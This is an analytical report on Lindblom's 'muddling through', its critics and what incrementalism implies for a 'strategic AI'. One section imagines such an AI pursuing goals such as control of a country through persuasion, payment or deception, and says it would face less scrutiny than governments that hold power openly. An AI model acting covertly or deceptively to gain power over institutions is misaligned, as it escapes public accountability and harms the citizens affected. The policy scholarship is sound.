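# Incrementalism and Comprehensive Planning in Public Policy, and What They Imply for AI Strategy

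## Two ways of making policy and the question they raise about AI

Incrementalism is the view that governments make policy by small steps and limited analysis, and that they usually should. Political scientists contrast it with comprehensive planning, in which a government first sets its goals, then examines all the important alternatives and their consequences, and chooses the best. The debate goes back to a ten-page article that Charles Lindblom, a Yale economist who had turned to the study of politics, published in *Public Administration Review* in 1959. It became the journal's most cited article, and more than 40 anthologies have reprinted it, as Bendor noted in *Incrementalism* (2015). The same debate now bears on how far an AI system much better at analysis than any ministry could plan and carry out large changes in society.

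### An official with an inflation problem

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an administrator who has to formulate policy on inflation. He could start by listing every value the policy affects (full employment, reasonable business profits, protecting small savings, avoiding a stock market crash) and ranking them. To do this properly, he would have to find out what members of society care about and calculate how much of each value is worth how much of every other. He would then list all possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets under strict central control to removing all public controls. Finally, he would use economic theory to compare them and choose the one that yields the most of what people value.

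Or he could take a much more modest approach. He makes level prices his goal, perhaps qualified by one or two others such as full employment. He disregards most other social values for now and doesn't rank even the few he keeps. He compares a handful of measures, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, chooses one and watches what happens. He expects it to work only in part, and he expects to face the same problem again before long.

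The first procedure is comprehensive planning, which Lindblom called the "root" method and later the "synoptic" one. The second is the method of successive limited comparisons, which he called the "branch" method. Policymakers using it compare a few familiar options that differ slightly from present policy, choose one, observe the results, and repeat. Its popular name is "muddling through," which Lindblom put in his title knowing that it sounded like an insult. The names "root" and "branch" describe where each method begins. The economist John Kay explains that the root method evaluates the options comprehensively against defined objectives, while the branch method builds outward from the current situation by small degrees.

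The two methods differ mostly in how they handle values. Under the root method, the official must decide how much unemployment he would accept to lower inflation by a point before he looks at any policy. Under the branch method, he finds out by choosing between policies. When he prefers one of two packages, one with slightly more inflation and slightly less unemployment than the other, he has made the trade-off, even if he couldn't have stated it beforehand. In a later essay on government budgets, *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) compared this to shopping. Someone buying a car compares the cars available, rather than first settling the relative worth of speed, status and good looks and then searching for the model that fits. Some of the values, such as looks, may come to mind only during the comparison.

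The two methods also differ over what makes a policy good. Under the root method, a good policy is the best available means to an agreed end. Under the branch method, the usual sign of a good policy is that the people who study it agree on it, even if they want it for different reasons. This contrast comes from a table in the 1959 article, reproduced on the University of Utah's teaching page *Muddling Through*. The table also compares how much each method depends on theory. The comprehensive planner relies heavily on theory because nobody has experience of options such as an economy without prices, while an official who makes one small comparison after another can rely mostly on how the last measure turned out.

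Lindblom's 1961 essay gives the fullest early definition of the branch method, which he there called the incremental method. Its practitioner:

- considers only politically relevant options, which typically differ a little from existing policy;
- analyses only those respects in which the options differ from one another;
- treats the decision as one in a series;
- weighs values at the margin, a bit more of this against a bit less of that;
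- mixes judgements of value with predictions of fact;
- attends to only a few of the values that matter.

The second item saves more work than it might seem to. If two measures against inflation would affect small savers identically, the official can leave small savers out of the comparison, however much he cares about them. Lindblom expected the last item to shock readers.

Nobody has ever fully carried out the root method. Edward Banfield, an American political scientist who wrote on city planning, defined a rational decision in nearly the same way in *Ends and Means in Planning*. The decision-maker lists every available action, identifies everything that would follow from each, and selects the action with the preferred consequences. Banfield added that no choice can be perfectly rational by this standard, since the possible actions are very many and perhaps infinite. The remaining disagreement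 is therefore over whether an official who cannot examine everything should try to examine more or work by a different method.

### Where the two methods came from

Comprehensive planning is an old ambition, but in 1950s America it had new tools. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) traced them to the Second World War, when scientists, mathematicians and statisticians began working on military management and logistics and named the work operations research. Operations research typically produced a mathematical model that a computer could solve to find the best allocation of aircraft, spare parts or fuel.

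After the war much of this work went on at the RAND Corporation, which began in December 1945 as a research project for the US Air Force inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit body in 1948. RAND's analysts wanted to move from narrow operational questions to broader ones, such as which bombers to build and where to base them, and they called this broader work systems analysis. Hoag (1956), in *An Introduction to Systems Analysis*, a talk to visiting Air Force officers, defined it as a systematic examination of a problem of choice in which the analyst makes each step explicit wherever possible. Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, gave a fuller definition, in which the analyst compares alternative future courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. This is recognisably the root method, without the requirement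 that the analysis be exhaustive.

Policy analyses varied in how much they left out, but even one of the most thorough compared only three options. In 1975 RAND and the Dutch government began to study ways of protecting the Oosterschelde, the largest Dutch estuary, from flooding. They examined seven kinds of consequence, including cost, ecology, fishing, shipping and the national economy, and built new computer models of estuaries and coastal seas for the work. Fisher and Walker report that the Dutch parliament then relied in large part on the study when it chose a multi-billion-dollar storm barrier ten kilometres long.

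Some of the sharpest doubts about extending these tools came from inside RAND. Charles Hitch, one of its leading economists, called operations research "the art of suboptimizing", by which he meant solving lower-level problems well. In a passage that Lindblom quoted at length, Hitch estimated that the analyst's special competence falls by an order of magnitude with each higher level of decision-making. He thought a simple model could capture most of what matters about traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial part of the reality behind a major foreign policy decision.

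The branch method owes more to Simon, who trained as a political scientist and later won the Nobel prize in economics. He studied how people choose when they lack the abilities economic theory assumes. The theory's "economic man" knows his options and their consequences, has a stable ranking of outcomes, and can compute which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) instead offered a model for organisms with limited computational ability. RAND issued this first version, which Simon wrote as a consultant there, so the two lines of thought were more closely connected than the later quarrel might suggest.

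In 1957 Simon named the idea bounded rationality, meaning choice under limits of knowledge, attention and calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide family of theories. Simon's own theory centered on what he called satisficing, which means setting a standard of "good enough" and searching until something meets it. His example was a person selling a house who decides that $15,000 is acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller can take the first that meets that price, without having to work out the best price the market might produce.

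The reduction in calculation can be enormous. In the published version of 1955, Simon described an experiment with two chess positions from the middle of a game. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for lines that led to clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each case. Two positions are too few for a real test, and Simon offered the figure as a rough estimate. But the example shows what he meant by a limit of calculation. The rules of chess determine every consequence, both players can see the whole board, and what counts as winning is not in dispute, so the only thing a player lacks is the capacity to work it all out.

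Satisficing differs from the branch method in how widely it lets a decision-maker search. A satisficer may search anywhere and can stop at an option very unlike the present policy, while Lindblom's official stays close to that policy. Lindblom treated Simon's satisficing and the branch method as two of several ways to simplify a decision. Simon, in turn, saw optimisation and satisficing as two ways to make a problem manageable, not as opposites. In his Nobel lecture, he said that the builder of a practical model can simplify the world until the best answer becomes computable, or can keep more of the world in the model and accept an answer that is good enough.

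### Small steps and limited study

For twenty years readers used "incrementalism" to mean two different things, and Lindblom conceded in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that his own writing had encouraged this. The article distinguishes incremental politics from incremental analysis. Incremental politics is political change by small steps, whatever kind of analysis lies behind it. Incremental analysis is a way of studying policy. Its simplest form considers only options that differ slightly from existing policy. Its fuller form, disjointed incrementalism, combines simplifying methods that support one another: considering few options, attending more to ills that need a remedy than to ideals, using trial and error, and dividing the work among many parties.

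Small moves can follow from heavy analysis. In 1968 RAND began to work for the City of New York, whose fire department faced a rising number of alarms. One of its problems was what to do when a serious fire emptied several firehouses at once and left their neighbourhoods without cover. The remedy is to move other companies into some of the empty houses for a few hours, and the department's traditional way of choosing which ones had stopped working. Warren Walker and Peter Kolesar turned the choice into a problem in mathematical programming, and their paper on it won the 1974 Lanchester Prize, an award in operations research. As a change in public policy this was slight: existing fire companies drove to different existing buildings. As analysis it was among the more elaborate things that anyone had done for a city government. (The account by Fisher and Walker calls the fire project the most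 successful of RAND's work for New York, though Walker was writing about his own project.)

The reverse, a large step based on little analysis, also happens. Lindblom described a president and a few advisers who agree to greatly expand highway building for the sake of national defence, less congestion and economic development. They don't consider road deaths, the homes that the new roads will destroy, the profits of existing toll roads, or how the money will be divided among the fifty states. Lindblom called the case hypothetical but admitted that it was not very hypothetical. Congress had approved the interstate highway system in 1956. The case meets only part of his definition of the incremental method, since the planners neglect most of the relevant values but do not stay close to existing policy.

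When the highway bill in the example reaches Congress, state representatives and toll-road authorities speak up and win changes to it. Years later, churchmen notice that people are driving on Sundays instead of attending church, and look for ways to draw them back, perhaps without ever connecting the lower attendance with the bill. Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment, meaning coordination that arises as many decision-makers with different interests respond to one another without a central plan. His case for the branch method rests partly on it, because one party may defend values that another neglects.

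Distinguishing the two senses weakens some familiar arguments. A government that makes a sudden, sweeping reform has departed from incremental politics, but it may have studied the reform no better than it studies anything else. And a legislature may learn from a better computer model exactly which large reform would be best, yet be no more able to pass it.

### The same question about a machine

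In this report, a strategic AI is one that pursues a large, long-range goal by acting through governments, firms and other institutions. The goal might be to end a disease, remake an energy system or gain control of a country. If governments cannot plan comprehensively, do the same limits apply to a strategic AI?

The answer depends on what holds governments back. Bendor identifies two foundations of Lindblom's attack on comprehensive planning (the "root method"), the cognitive limits of individuals and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy making, and judges that the evidence for both has grown since 1959. A machine that thinks better than people do would loosen the cognitive limits, but its effect on conflicts over preferences is much less obvious. Bendor also separates the attack on comprehensive planning from the argument for small steps, since either could be wrong even if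 the other is right. An AI might escape the limits that defeat human planners and still do best with small steps, or it might be unable to plan comprehensively and do better with an occasional large change.

Information is a third candidate, and it is hard to classify. Simon always paired two limits, access to information and capacity to compute. A chess player is short only of computing capacity, but the official with the inflation problem is also short of information, because no file in the ministry records how firms will react to an untried measure or how much the public would mind the side effects. Greater intelligence could also help with information. Simon observed that the state of information can be regarded as a property of the person deciding as much as of the surroundings, and an AI that drew more out of the same statistics would in effect be better informed. How far that could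 go is one of the main points on which writers about AI disagree.

Governments and AIs differ in two ways that complicate any inference from one to the other. First, a government has many conflicting aims. For example, one legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them only as a means to full employment. An AI may have a single goal, in which case it has no conflicts among its own aims to resolve before it can plan. However, the people it acts through would still have conflicting aims, and an AI that served many users or absorbed a mixture of values in training might not have a single goal.

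The second difference is authority. A government can legislate, tax, and send the police. Its proposals have to get past veto points, the places in a political process where someone can stop them, but a measure that survives has the force of law. An AI may hold no office and have no right to command anyone. It would then depend on persuasion, payment, deception, or the willingness of officials to act on its advice, and if it worked through a legislature, it would face the same veto points. That could make it weaker than a government with the same plan, but also freer, because the procedures that slow a ministry down, such as hearings, published budgets and elections, apply to those who hold power openly. Officials might also hand some of their authority to an AI, which would shrink this difference.

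## The case for small steps and limited analysis

Lindblom had several reasons for preferring small steps, and some of them would still hold if the analyst were better. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an encyclopedia article, divides the obstacles to rational choice into disagreement over objectives and inadequate knowledge. Inadequate knowledge covers both of the limits Simon described, limited access to information and limited capacity to compute.

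### Problems too large for a mind or a committee

In his 1961 essay, Lindblom took the US federal budget as his main example. The budget totaled about $70 billion, and the document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of printed committee hearings. The Department of Defense alone bought forty times as many products as the retailer Sears Roebuck sold. To review all this comprehensively, Congress would have to make thousands of comparisons between uses of money and know a great deal about the economy and what citizens want. Lindblom thought that most of these comparisons were never made, and that when officials agreed on a budget, it was partly because they had all missed the questions that might have divided them.

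Many reformers accepted this and still wanted Congress to get as close to a full review as it could. Lindblom thought that trying harder might make the decisions worse, since a person who takes on more than he can handle may end up choosing arbitrarily without noticing. For some problems, he said, it would be more rational to flip a coin. People choose an occupation or decide to marry after limited analysis, and he admitted doing the same.

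Lindblom concluded that an organisation can raise this limit by dividing up the work, but can't remove it. The people at the top still have to coordinate the parts and settle whatever doesn't divide neatly, and the best way to divide the work changes with conditions. Subordinates misreport facts, often on purpose, and each subcommittee develops its own aims.

A stronger analyst would weaken this premise more than any of the others. An AI can already read 2,000 pages quickly, and one that did all its own analysis would have fewer subordinates to mislead it. But it would still depend on people for some facts, including what citizens want, which budget documents don't contain.

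### Aims that nobody can rank in advance

The 1959 article describes an official who must rehouse the tenants of buildings due for demolition. He wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants suitable homes, avoid friction in the neighbourhoods that receive them, and persuade people rather than force them. Ranking these aims wouldn't help him much, because he needs to know how much extra delay he would accept to avoid a given amount of friction. That depends on how much delay and friction there already are.

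The difficulty grows with large totals. Lindblom suspected that a budget director asked to weigh a 10 per cent increase in welfare spending against some increase in defence could believe he was thinking about it while doing nothing that deserved to be called calculation. The director would do better to compare one newly proposed military programme with one newly proposed welfare programme and let the totals follow. Lindblom suggested that a member of Congress should ask each major part of the government for a few programmes at the edge of its budget and specialise in comparing those. He even thought Congress might stop formally reviewing the whole budget and keep the document for reference.

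Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist whose reply appeared with the essay, doubted that officials could get by with so little. Even a narrow government measure changes what firms produce and what households can buy. To judge it, an official must decide whether market prices are a fair measure of what those goods are worth, and how to compare a gain to one household with a loss to another. Bergson argued that these decisions leave the official committed to about as much as the economists Lindblom was criticising. Bergson was surely right that the official needs some general principles. But a rule for valuing goods is much less than a ranking of everything a society cares about, and Lindblom's official could adopt the rule and keep the rest of his method.

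Lindblom also thought that people learn what they value partly by living with the results of earlier choices, so that over the long run policies shape aims as much as the reverse. If so, some of the information a comprehensive planner needs does not exist when he makes the plan, however intelligent he is. He could at best predict how people's wishes will change, and would then have to choose between serving their present wishes and the predicted ones. Bergson answered that choices repeat themselves, so rational people's values can't be very unstable. Both may be right about different cases. Voters have years of experience with income tax, but they had very little with a national motorway network before anyone built one.

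### Agreement without a shared purpose

This difficulty would arise even if one person made every decision. In government, people also disagree about aims, and one legislator's end (lower taxes, say) may be only a means for another. Lindblom gave three reasons why an official can't simply adopt the majority's aims. A vote for a candidate doesn't show support for that candidate's position on any particular issue. Most policy choices, including nearly all budget choices, never come up in an election. And citizens don't fully agree on majority rule itself, since many think that people who care more, or who have more at stake, should sometimes count for more. The United States, for example, put some farm policies to a vote among only certain categories of farmers.

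People who can't agree on aims may still agree on what to do. Lindblom's example in 1959 was old age insurance, which Congress kept extending. Liberals apparently wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives hoped that public pensions would reduce union demands for private ones. If they had needed to agree on aims first, they might not have agreed on anything. Discussing specific proposals also helps because people whose ideologies clash may still make the same small trade-off, and practical constraints often lead them to reconsider what they want.

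The branch method's working test of a good policy is agreement. This seems a weak test, because a committee can agree on something foolish, and Lindblom himself had said that shared ignorance produces agreement. He therefore added the condition that each party must have worked out the policy's drawbacks as that party sees them. His example was spending on the inspection of tax returns, which would apparently bring in more money than it cost. One group of legislators wants the revenue, another would be happy to see the income tax weakened, and a third supports the tax but dislikes having officials pry into private affairs. Each group can weigh the drawbacks of inspection for itself, but all three would not accept any single total, so nobody can show that the policy they arrive at is the least burdensome way to reach "the" objective.

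Lindblom defended the test by analogy with markets. Economists usually judge an allocation of goods by whether buyers and sellers could freely compare and choose, rather than by who ended up with what. He wanted to judge policies the same way, by the process that produced them. The analogy is incomplete because economists have at least a rough account of when competition works, but Lindblom admitted that, for lack of research, nobody could yet say when political adjustment works.

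This premise is about disagreement, which a better analyst would not eliminate. But an AI might be very good at finding policies that people with conflicting purposes would all accept. That would make it better at the branch method without bringing it closer to comprehensive planning.

### Mistakes that stay cheap

In 1959 Lindblom gave several reasons why a series of small changes protects policymakers from serious and lasting mistakes. They have learned something from earlier steps about what similar steps will do. They don't need to predict the effects of a large change, because they don't expect any measure to be final. Each step also tests the predictions behind the previous one. If something goes wrong, they can often correct it sooner than if they acted rarely and on a large scale.

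The first two reasons would matter less to a planner who could predict well. The others concern facts that nobody knows until someone tries the measure, such as how firms will react to a new tax. A very intelligent planner might learn more from each trial and so need fewer trials, but it would still need some wherever the existing evidence fits more than one prediction.

In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke set out where this reasoning applies. They sorted decisions by the size of the change and by how well the people deciding understand it. Comprehensive analysis can succeed where the change is small and well understood, as in some technical and administrative work. Disjointed incrementalism suits ordinary politics, which makes small changes that nobody understands well. Wars, revolutions and crises bring large changes that are poorly understood.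 Braybrooke and Lindblom had no method for large changes that decision-makers understand well, a category they associated with utopian thinking. A superhuman planner, if anyone could build one, would supposedly make decisions of this last kind.

Small steps are low-risk only if someone can reverse them. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), which tests five assumptions behind the 1959 argument, notes that theories of path dependency have challenged one of them. Path dependency means that early choices limit later ones, because people build careers, businesses and laws around what was chosen first. A minor subsidy can gain thousands of recipients who will fight to keep it. The University of Utah page, drawing on Lindblom, recommends choosing steps that widen later options rather than close them, and building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start.

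A series of small steps can also stall. *Lindblom's lament* observes that Lindblom spent his career criticising people who want to work out the best policy from scratch whenever conditions change, and said very little about governments that do nothing. If no second step follows, nobody corrects the mistakes in the first. A government that keeps taking small steps may still end up at a local optimum, a policy better than any similar one but worse than a very different one the government never examined.

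### How others repair what a planner neglects

The branch method saves the most work by leaving important consequences out of the analysis. This would be reckless if nobody else ever considered them, but in Lindblom's highway example, the people whose interests the planners ignored correct the omission at different times and in different ways.

The toll-road authorities, the states and the planners don't have to consider one another's values, because they only need to agree on changes to the programme. Other groups wait for the debate in Congress or approach the officials who carry out the programme. The churches, which lose worshippers to Sunday driving, respond only years later.

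Lindblom meant the example to show only that decisions can be rational in this way, and it does show that a set of decisions can take account of values that individual decision-makers ignored. But the delay matters more than he allowed. He was willing to let a decade pass before anyone defended a neglected value. That may be tolerable for church attendance, since the churches can still do something about it, but a family whose house stood on the route would have lost it by then. Relying on others to repair harms works best when people can see the harms coming or undo them afterwards.

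Lindblom developed partisan mutual adjustment from an essay by Michael Polanyi that tried to generalise from how markets coordinate buyers and sellers. Polanyi described several centres facing a problem that none can solve alone. Each adjusts repeatedly to the others' positions until none needs to change further. Polanyi seemed to assume that the participants recognise a common problem and cooperate on it, but Lindblom dropped both assumptions. His participants are partisans who care about different things and may not know that they are solving a problem together. Wikisum's *Lindblom the intelligence of democracy*, a page of reading notes on his 1965 book, gives the example of pedestrians who pass one another on the right without anyone directing them.

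Partisans can adjust to one another in three ways:

- **Atomistic:** a group ignores the effects of its decisions on others, who then have to adapt. The highway planners treat the churches like this.
- **Deferential:** a group avoids anything that would harm another group or provoke a response, and pursues its aims in the space that remains. Some members of Congress will drop a goal if it turns out to challenge the president's programme.
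- **Strategic:** groups try to influence one another by argument, threats, promises, alliances or direct obstruction. A senator who wants lower taxes may point a free-spending colleague to facts that matter for the colleague's own goals. The Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau, two federal agencies, exchanged promises and so produced a joint plan for the Missouri River.

One group may do all of these at once, ignoring some neighbours, deferring to others and bargaining with the rest. Suppose the highway planners publish a route. The toll authority works out what it will lose, threatens to fight the bill and obtains an exemption. The exemption would divert some traffic to a town, which complains to its senator, and the planners alter the route again. The toll authority had to understand only its own revenue and the town only its own streets, and they never had to agree on what the road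 system was for. The coordination is a by-product of their separate decisions, which is why Lindblom thought it dealt with both complexity and conflicting values. Political scientists had long valued dispersed decision-making because it prevents any one group from becoming too powerful. Lindblom asked whether it also makes policy more intelligent.

Lindblom offered his answer as hypotheses and asked for research on them. He proposed that any value some group thinks important can gain influence somewhere in the process, and that widely or strongly held values will tend to count for more. He also proposed that leaders seeking allies will define their group's interests in ways that others can accept. He expected that when a group becomes so frustrated that it might reject democratic government altogether, the others will see this and can make the concessions needed to keep its consent. Lindblom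 granted that this sometimes turns into blackmail, and he thought it perhaps had in the fight against desegregation. That is a large admission, because it means that a determined group can use the process to protect an injustice.

The hypotheses are also hard to reconcile with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, as the Wikisum notes point out. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a few mild conditions and always turn individual rankings into a consistent collective one. This would not have troubled Lindblom, who thought inconsistency between government programmes was inevitable and part of how adjustment works. A later result by the political scientist Richard McKelvey is a bigger problem for him. When a group decides several issues at once by majority vote, whoever controls the order of the votes can often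 lead it to almost any outcome. The outcome may then depend more on who sets the agenda than on how widely or strongly people hold their views.

### Interests without a watchdog

In 1959 Lindblom wrote that almost every interest has its watchdog. In a passage that *Assessing incrementalism* quotes, he concluded that the American system can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any attempt to think of everything. Critics answered that plenty of interests have no watchdog, or only a feeble one. Gerhard Colm of the National Planning Association, a second commentator on the 1961 essay, asked how unborn generations could express their preferences about programmes that will affect them. Bergson wondered whether an official who leaves something out, trusting others to pick it up, might often be disappointed.

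Lindblom argued in 1961 that an active minority can stand in for everyone else if its members' concerns, and the strength of those concerns, roughly match those of the wider public. He did not claim that every interest had a watchdog strong enough to protect it. His condition is hard to meet because people with money, time and organisation are more likely to take part. In 1979 he acknowledged that unequal influence is a defect of partisan mutual adjustment, but argued that a central authority may represent the weak no better, because the groups that dominate bargaining are likely to influence the central planner as well.

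This has some force as an argument against centralising power to help the weak, but it is less convincing for people who cannot take part at all. Future generations have no bargaining power under any arrangement, so they depend on someone with influence choosing to care about them, and a central planner could do that. Colm thought public argument gives such interests a little protection. A defence contractor who wants a larger military budget can't win support by saying it would be good for business, so he has to appeal to national security, and others can then hold him to it.

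Lindblom grew less confident in partisan mutual adjustment. By 1979 he thought it worked reasonably well on ordinary questions but was weak or absent on the largest ones, about the basic economic and political order, where business and other elites had shaped what people were willing to consider. *Assessing incrementalism* concludes that globalisation and "culture wars" have since made his assumption of a strong national consensus on values untenable. In *On democratic intelligence and failure*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022) criticise the long debate over incrementalism for neglecting how politics changes, above all through growing political fragmentation. Having more parties may mean more watchdogs, but also more people who must agree to a correction.

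### Incomplete by design

*Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom's 1979 article, gives the most general form of the argument. Lindblom wrote that nobody, not even a research team with the best computers, can complete the analysis of a complex social problem, because too many values interact, too many policies are possible, and their consequences extend into an uncertain future. Every analysis therefore leaves things out, and the analyst can either choose what to omit or let the omissions happen by accident.

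In one of Lindblom's earlier examples, economists who study more generous unemployment benefits usually leave it to psychologists to estimate how many people will pretend that they can't find work. An economist who knows that she has left this out can say so, and a psychologist can then take it up, but if she thinks her analysis covers everything, she won't warn anyone about the gap. RAND's Oosterschelde study, which compared only three options, was also incomplete by design, although it was far more elaborate than anything he expected of an ordinary official.

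Disjointed incrementalism is one way to plan what an analysis will leave out. The analyst compares a few options and expects to make corrections later. Lindblom admitted that the method was badly flawed, but he thought it better than aiming at completeness, because an analyst who does that inevitably falls short and has no plan for what to omit. In his view, most of the method's faults called for using it more skilfully, and only a few called for abandoning it. He blamed the slowness of American policy on the many groups that can veto a change, and he pointed out that small steps in quick succession can transform a society sooner than rare large ones.

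Later practice partly supports him. Bendor found that disjointed incrementalism has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main parts (searching close to the present option, adapting repeatedly, and dividing the work among many minds) are thriving in computer science and operations research. People in those fields often combine them with optimisation, a technique from comprehensive planning, so an analyst can search a narrow range of options and still calculate the best one within it.

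Lindblom had considered his two great difficulties, complexity and disagreement about values, one at a time in 1961. If everyone agreed on values but the problem was too complex for any person or committee to grasp, he would still consider dividing it among partisan groups. A sufficiently good analyst would remove that reason for dividing it. If people disagreed about values, the case for mutual adjustment would survive however good the analyst was, because there would be no agreed aim to calculate from. His claim about computers doesn't settle what would happen with a planner that was far better than any ministry but still had to leave things out. Such a planner might leave out much less and choose its omissions better, and it could then consider policies much further from existing ones than Lindblom thought wise for people.

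## The case for comprehensive analysis and large steps

Few of Lindblom's critics defended the root method as he had described it. Most agreed that nobody can examine every option, but they doubted that officials should therefore study little or change little, and some were concerned with only one of these conclusions. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that ignorance alone does not make anyone cautious. For example, a president may understand a bank failure poorly but want to look decisive, believe the whole banking system is at fault and face few constraints from other institutions. That president may well gamble on a large change. In Lindblom's account, much of the caution came from the competing interests around the official.

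### Dror's three conditions

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that the branch method is suitable only when the results of present policy are broadly satisfactory, the problems stay much the same over time, and so do the available means of dealing with them.

Lindblom's argument needs each condition for a different reason. If present results are intolerable, an official who compares only policies close to the present one is choosing among intolerable policies. If the problem has changed, what the official learned from the last step may no longer apply. And if new means have appeared, as they often do in military technology, a search among familiar measures will miss them. Dror thought the conditions often held in stable societies but seldom in developing states that wanted rapid social change. He also worried that administrators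 already inclined to leave things alone could defend their habits by citing the article, in which a distinguished scholar called those habits a science.

Dror's alternative still used the branch method for some problems. An official first roughly estimates what the main options would yield, then decides whether the problem calls for low risk or for innovation. If low risk is enough, the official uses Lindblom's successive limited comparisons. If not, the official looks for new options and decides how far into the future to trace their consequences. Dror expected intuition and experience to matter throughout, so his approach also differed considerably from the root method.

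Lindblom published a short reply the same year, and in 1979 he answered the charge of inertia with his point that small steps can be taken in quick succession. *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* defends him on the same ground, arguing that a preference for marginal changes implies nothing about their pace or direction. For example, a government that raises a fuel tax slightly every three months is taking small steps, but it is not inert.

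Lindblom himself did not recommend his methods for every case. In 1965 he wrote of partisan mutual adjustment that "a general endorsement of it seems as misplaced as a general condemnation," a line quoted in *Lindblom's lament*. He had conceded even more in 1953, when he and the political scientist Robert Dahl counted some larger changes as incremental, provided that people knew their consequences about as well as those of existing policy. By that definition, a country that copied a neighbour's well-tested pension system would be acting incrementally, even if it replaced its entire existing system.

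This answers the charge of conservatism, but it is a weaker reply to Dror's second and third conditions. Quick steps help only if the results of each step arrive before the next is due and their lessons still apply by then. When a problem changes faster than the evidence comes in, moving faster only increases the number of steps taken without relevant evidence.

Dror later came to treat crises as a normal part of policymaking. *Assessing incrementalism* cites the financial crisis that began in 2008 as a problem too wide for small national adjustments, since it called for sweeping measures by strong states acting together. That is fair about the size of the measures, but the leaders of the G-20, a group of large economies, met in November 2008, again in April 2009 and several times after that, which looks much like trying something and then correcting it.

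### Schultze and the facts that bargaining leaves out

The economist Charles Schultze ran the US Bureau of the Budget under President Lyndon Johnson while the government was trying to introduce programme budgeting, which groups spending by purpose and compares ways of achieving each purpose. In *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968), he defended systematic analysis of programmes as a corrective to political bargaining.

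Lindblom and Schultze largely agreed about how American budgeting worked. Lindblom observed in 1961 that Congress usually authorised spending without any formal process for considering the budget, and that the committees that authorised programmes worked largely apart from those that funded them. Legislators did not systematically weigh the costs of programmes against their benefits, or treat policymaking as a choice among alternatives. Lindblom thought much of this was defensible, but Schultze thought it meant that people were bargaining over programmes without knowing what the programmes did.

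Two legislators might disagree about a job-training scheme because one wants to reduce poverty and the other wants lower taxes. No study will resolve that difference, but any sensible bargain depends on how many trainees find work who would not have found it anyway. If neither legislator knows, they will end up arguing about how worthy the aim is. Schultze thought that a great many budget disputes were partly factual, like this one, and that bargaining settled the factual part poorly. He wanted analysts to join the bargaining as "partisan efficiency advocates," arguing for effective programmes as a farm lobby argues for farmers.

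Lindblom replied in 1979 that limited analysis is still analysis. He objected that Schultze had credited only formal techniques with rigour and had grouped incremental analysis with the crudities of politics. An official who compares three versions of the training scheme only where they differ is still analysing it. A lobbyist who looks for facts that might convert an opponent is also doing analysis, which Lindblom called partisan analysis.

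By this point Schultze and Lindblom held similar views. Schultze's efficiency advocate amounts to one of Lindblom's watchdogs, assigned to an interest that otherwise lacks one. The remaining practical question is who pays for a study that no organised group wants. The firms that run the training courses have no reason to find out that the courses don't work, and each taxpayer loses too little to look into it. Schultze has the stronger argument in cases like this.

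Dror, who wanted more analysis than either of them, doubted that Schultze's kind of analysis would be enough. He argued in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking* (Dror, 1969) that improvements have to reach a critical threshold before they affect policymaking as a whole. Programme budgeting and bodies like RAND might fall short of that threshold, because the rest of the system could neutralise whatever they contributed. An excellent report, even one from a superhuman analyst, would change little if it went to a committee with no time to read it and strong reasons to ignore it.

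### Etzioni's two cameras

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni presented mixed scanning in 1967 as a "third" approach to decisions. His example was a worldwide system of weather satellites. A comprehensive planner would photograph the whole sky in detail as often as possible, and would collect more pictures than anyone could analyse. An incrementalist would watch the places where storms had formed recently, and perhaps a few neighbouring regions, but would miss a storm that formed anywhere else. Etzioni proposed using two cameras, a wide-angle one to cover the whole sky in little detail and a second to photograph closely whatever looks suspicious in the first one's pictures. The system can still miss trouble visible only in a detailed picture, but it should catch an obvious storm in an unfamiliar place.

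To apply the method to policy, an official first lists all the main options that come to mind, including ones that people usually dismiss as unfeasible. The official then rejects any with a "crippling objection": the means don't exist, the option violates the basic values of those deciding, or people whose support it needs will block it. The official studies the remaining options in increasing detail, rejecting more each time until one is left. Etzioni also advised officials to carry out the chosen option in stages where possible, leaving the costliest and least reversible stages until last. This advice is also consistent with Lindblom's incrementalism.

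The two cameras correspond to two levels of decision, fundamental and incremental. In *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, Etzioni (2016) defined the method as a hierarchy in which incremental decisions prepare for fundamental ones or work out their details. The method includes rules for dividing effort between the levels according to the situation.

Etzioni used the distinction to reinterpret the evidence for incrementalism. Budgets mostly change a little from year to year, but he thought many of those small changes follow from an earlier large one. By his figures, American defence spending rose from 5 per cent of national output in 1950 to about 10 per cent in 1951, with the Korean War, and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. Someone who looked only at the later years would see only small changes. *Punctuated Equilibrium Models in Organizational Decision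 Making* notes that military budgets and the space programme became the usual examples of large change in this debate.

Etzioni thought small steps could go in circles, or in many directions at once, without a fundamental decision to guide them. Lindblom's defenders can reply that the fundamental decision is often visible only afterwards. In 1950, for example, nobody surveyed the alternatives and then chose a decade of spending at twice the old level, because the war forced the increase.

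Mixed scanning may not really be a third method. Unlike the branch method, it lets an official use the wide-angle camera to look at policies nothing like the present one. In other respects it belongs with Lindblom's methods, since it deliberately leaves most things unexamined. *Assessing incrementalism* observes that Lindblom eventually treated incremental and rational analysis as supporting each other, and that if incrementalism is always such a hybrid, it differs little from rational analysis.

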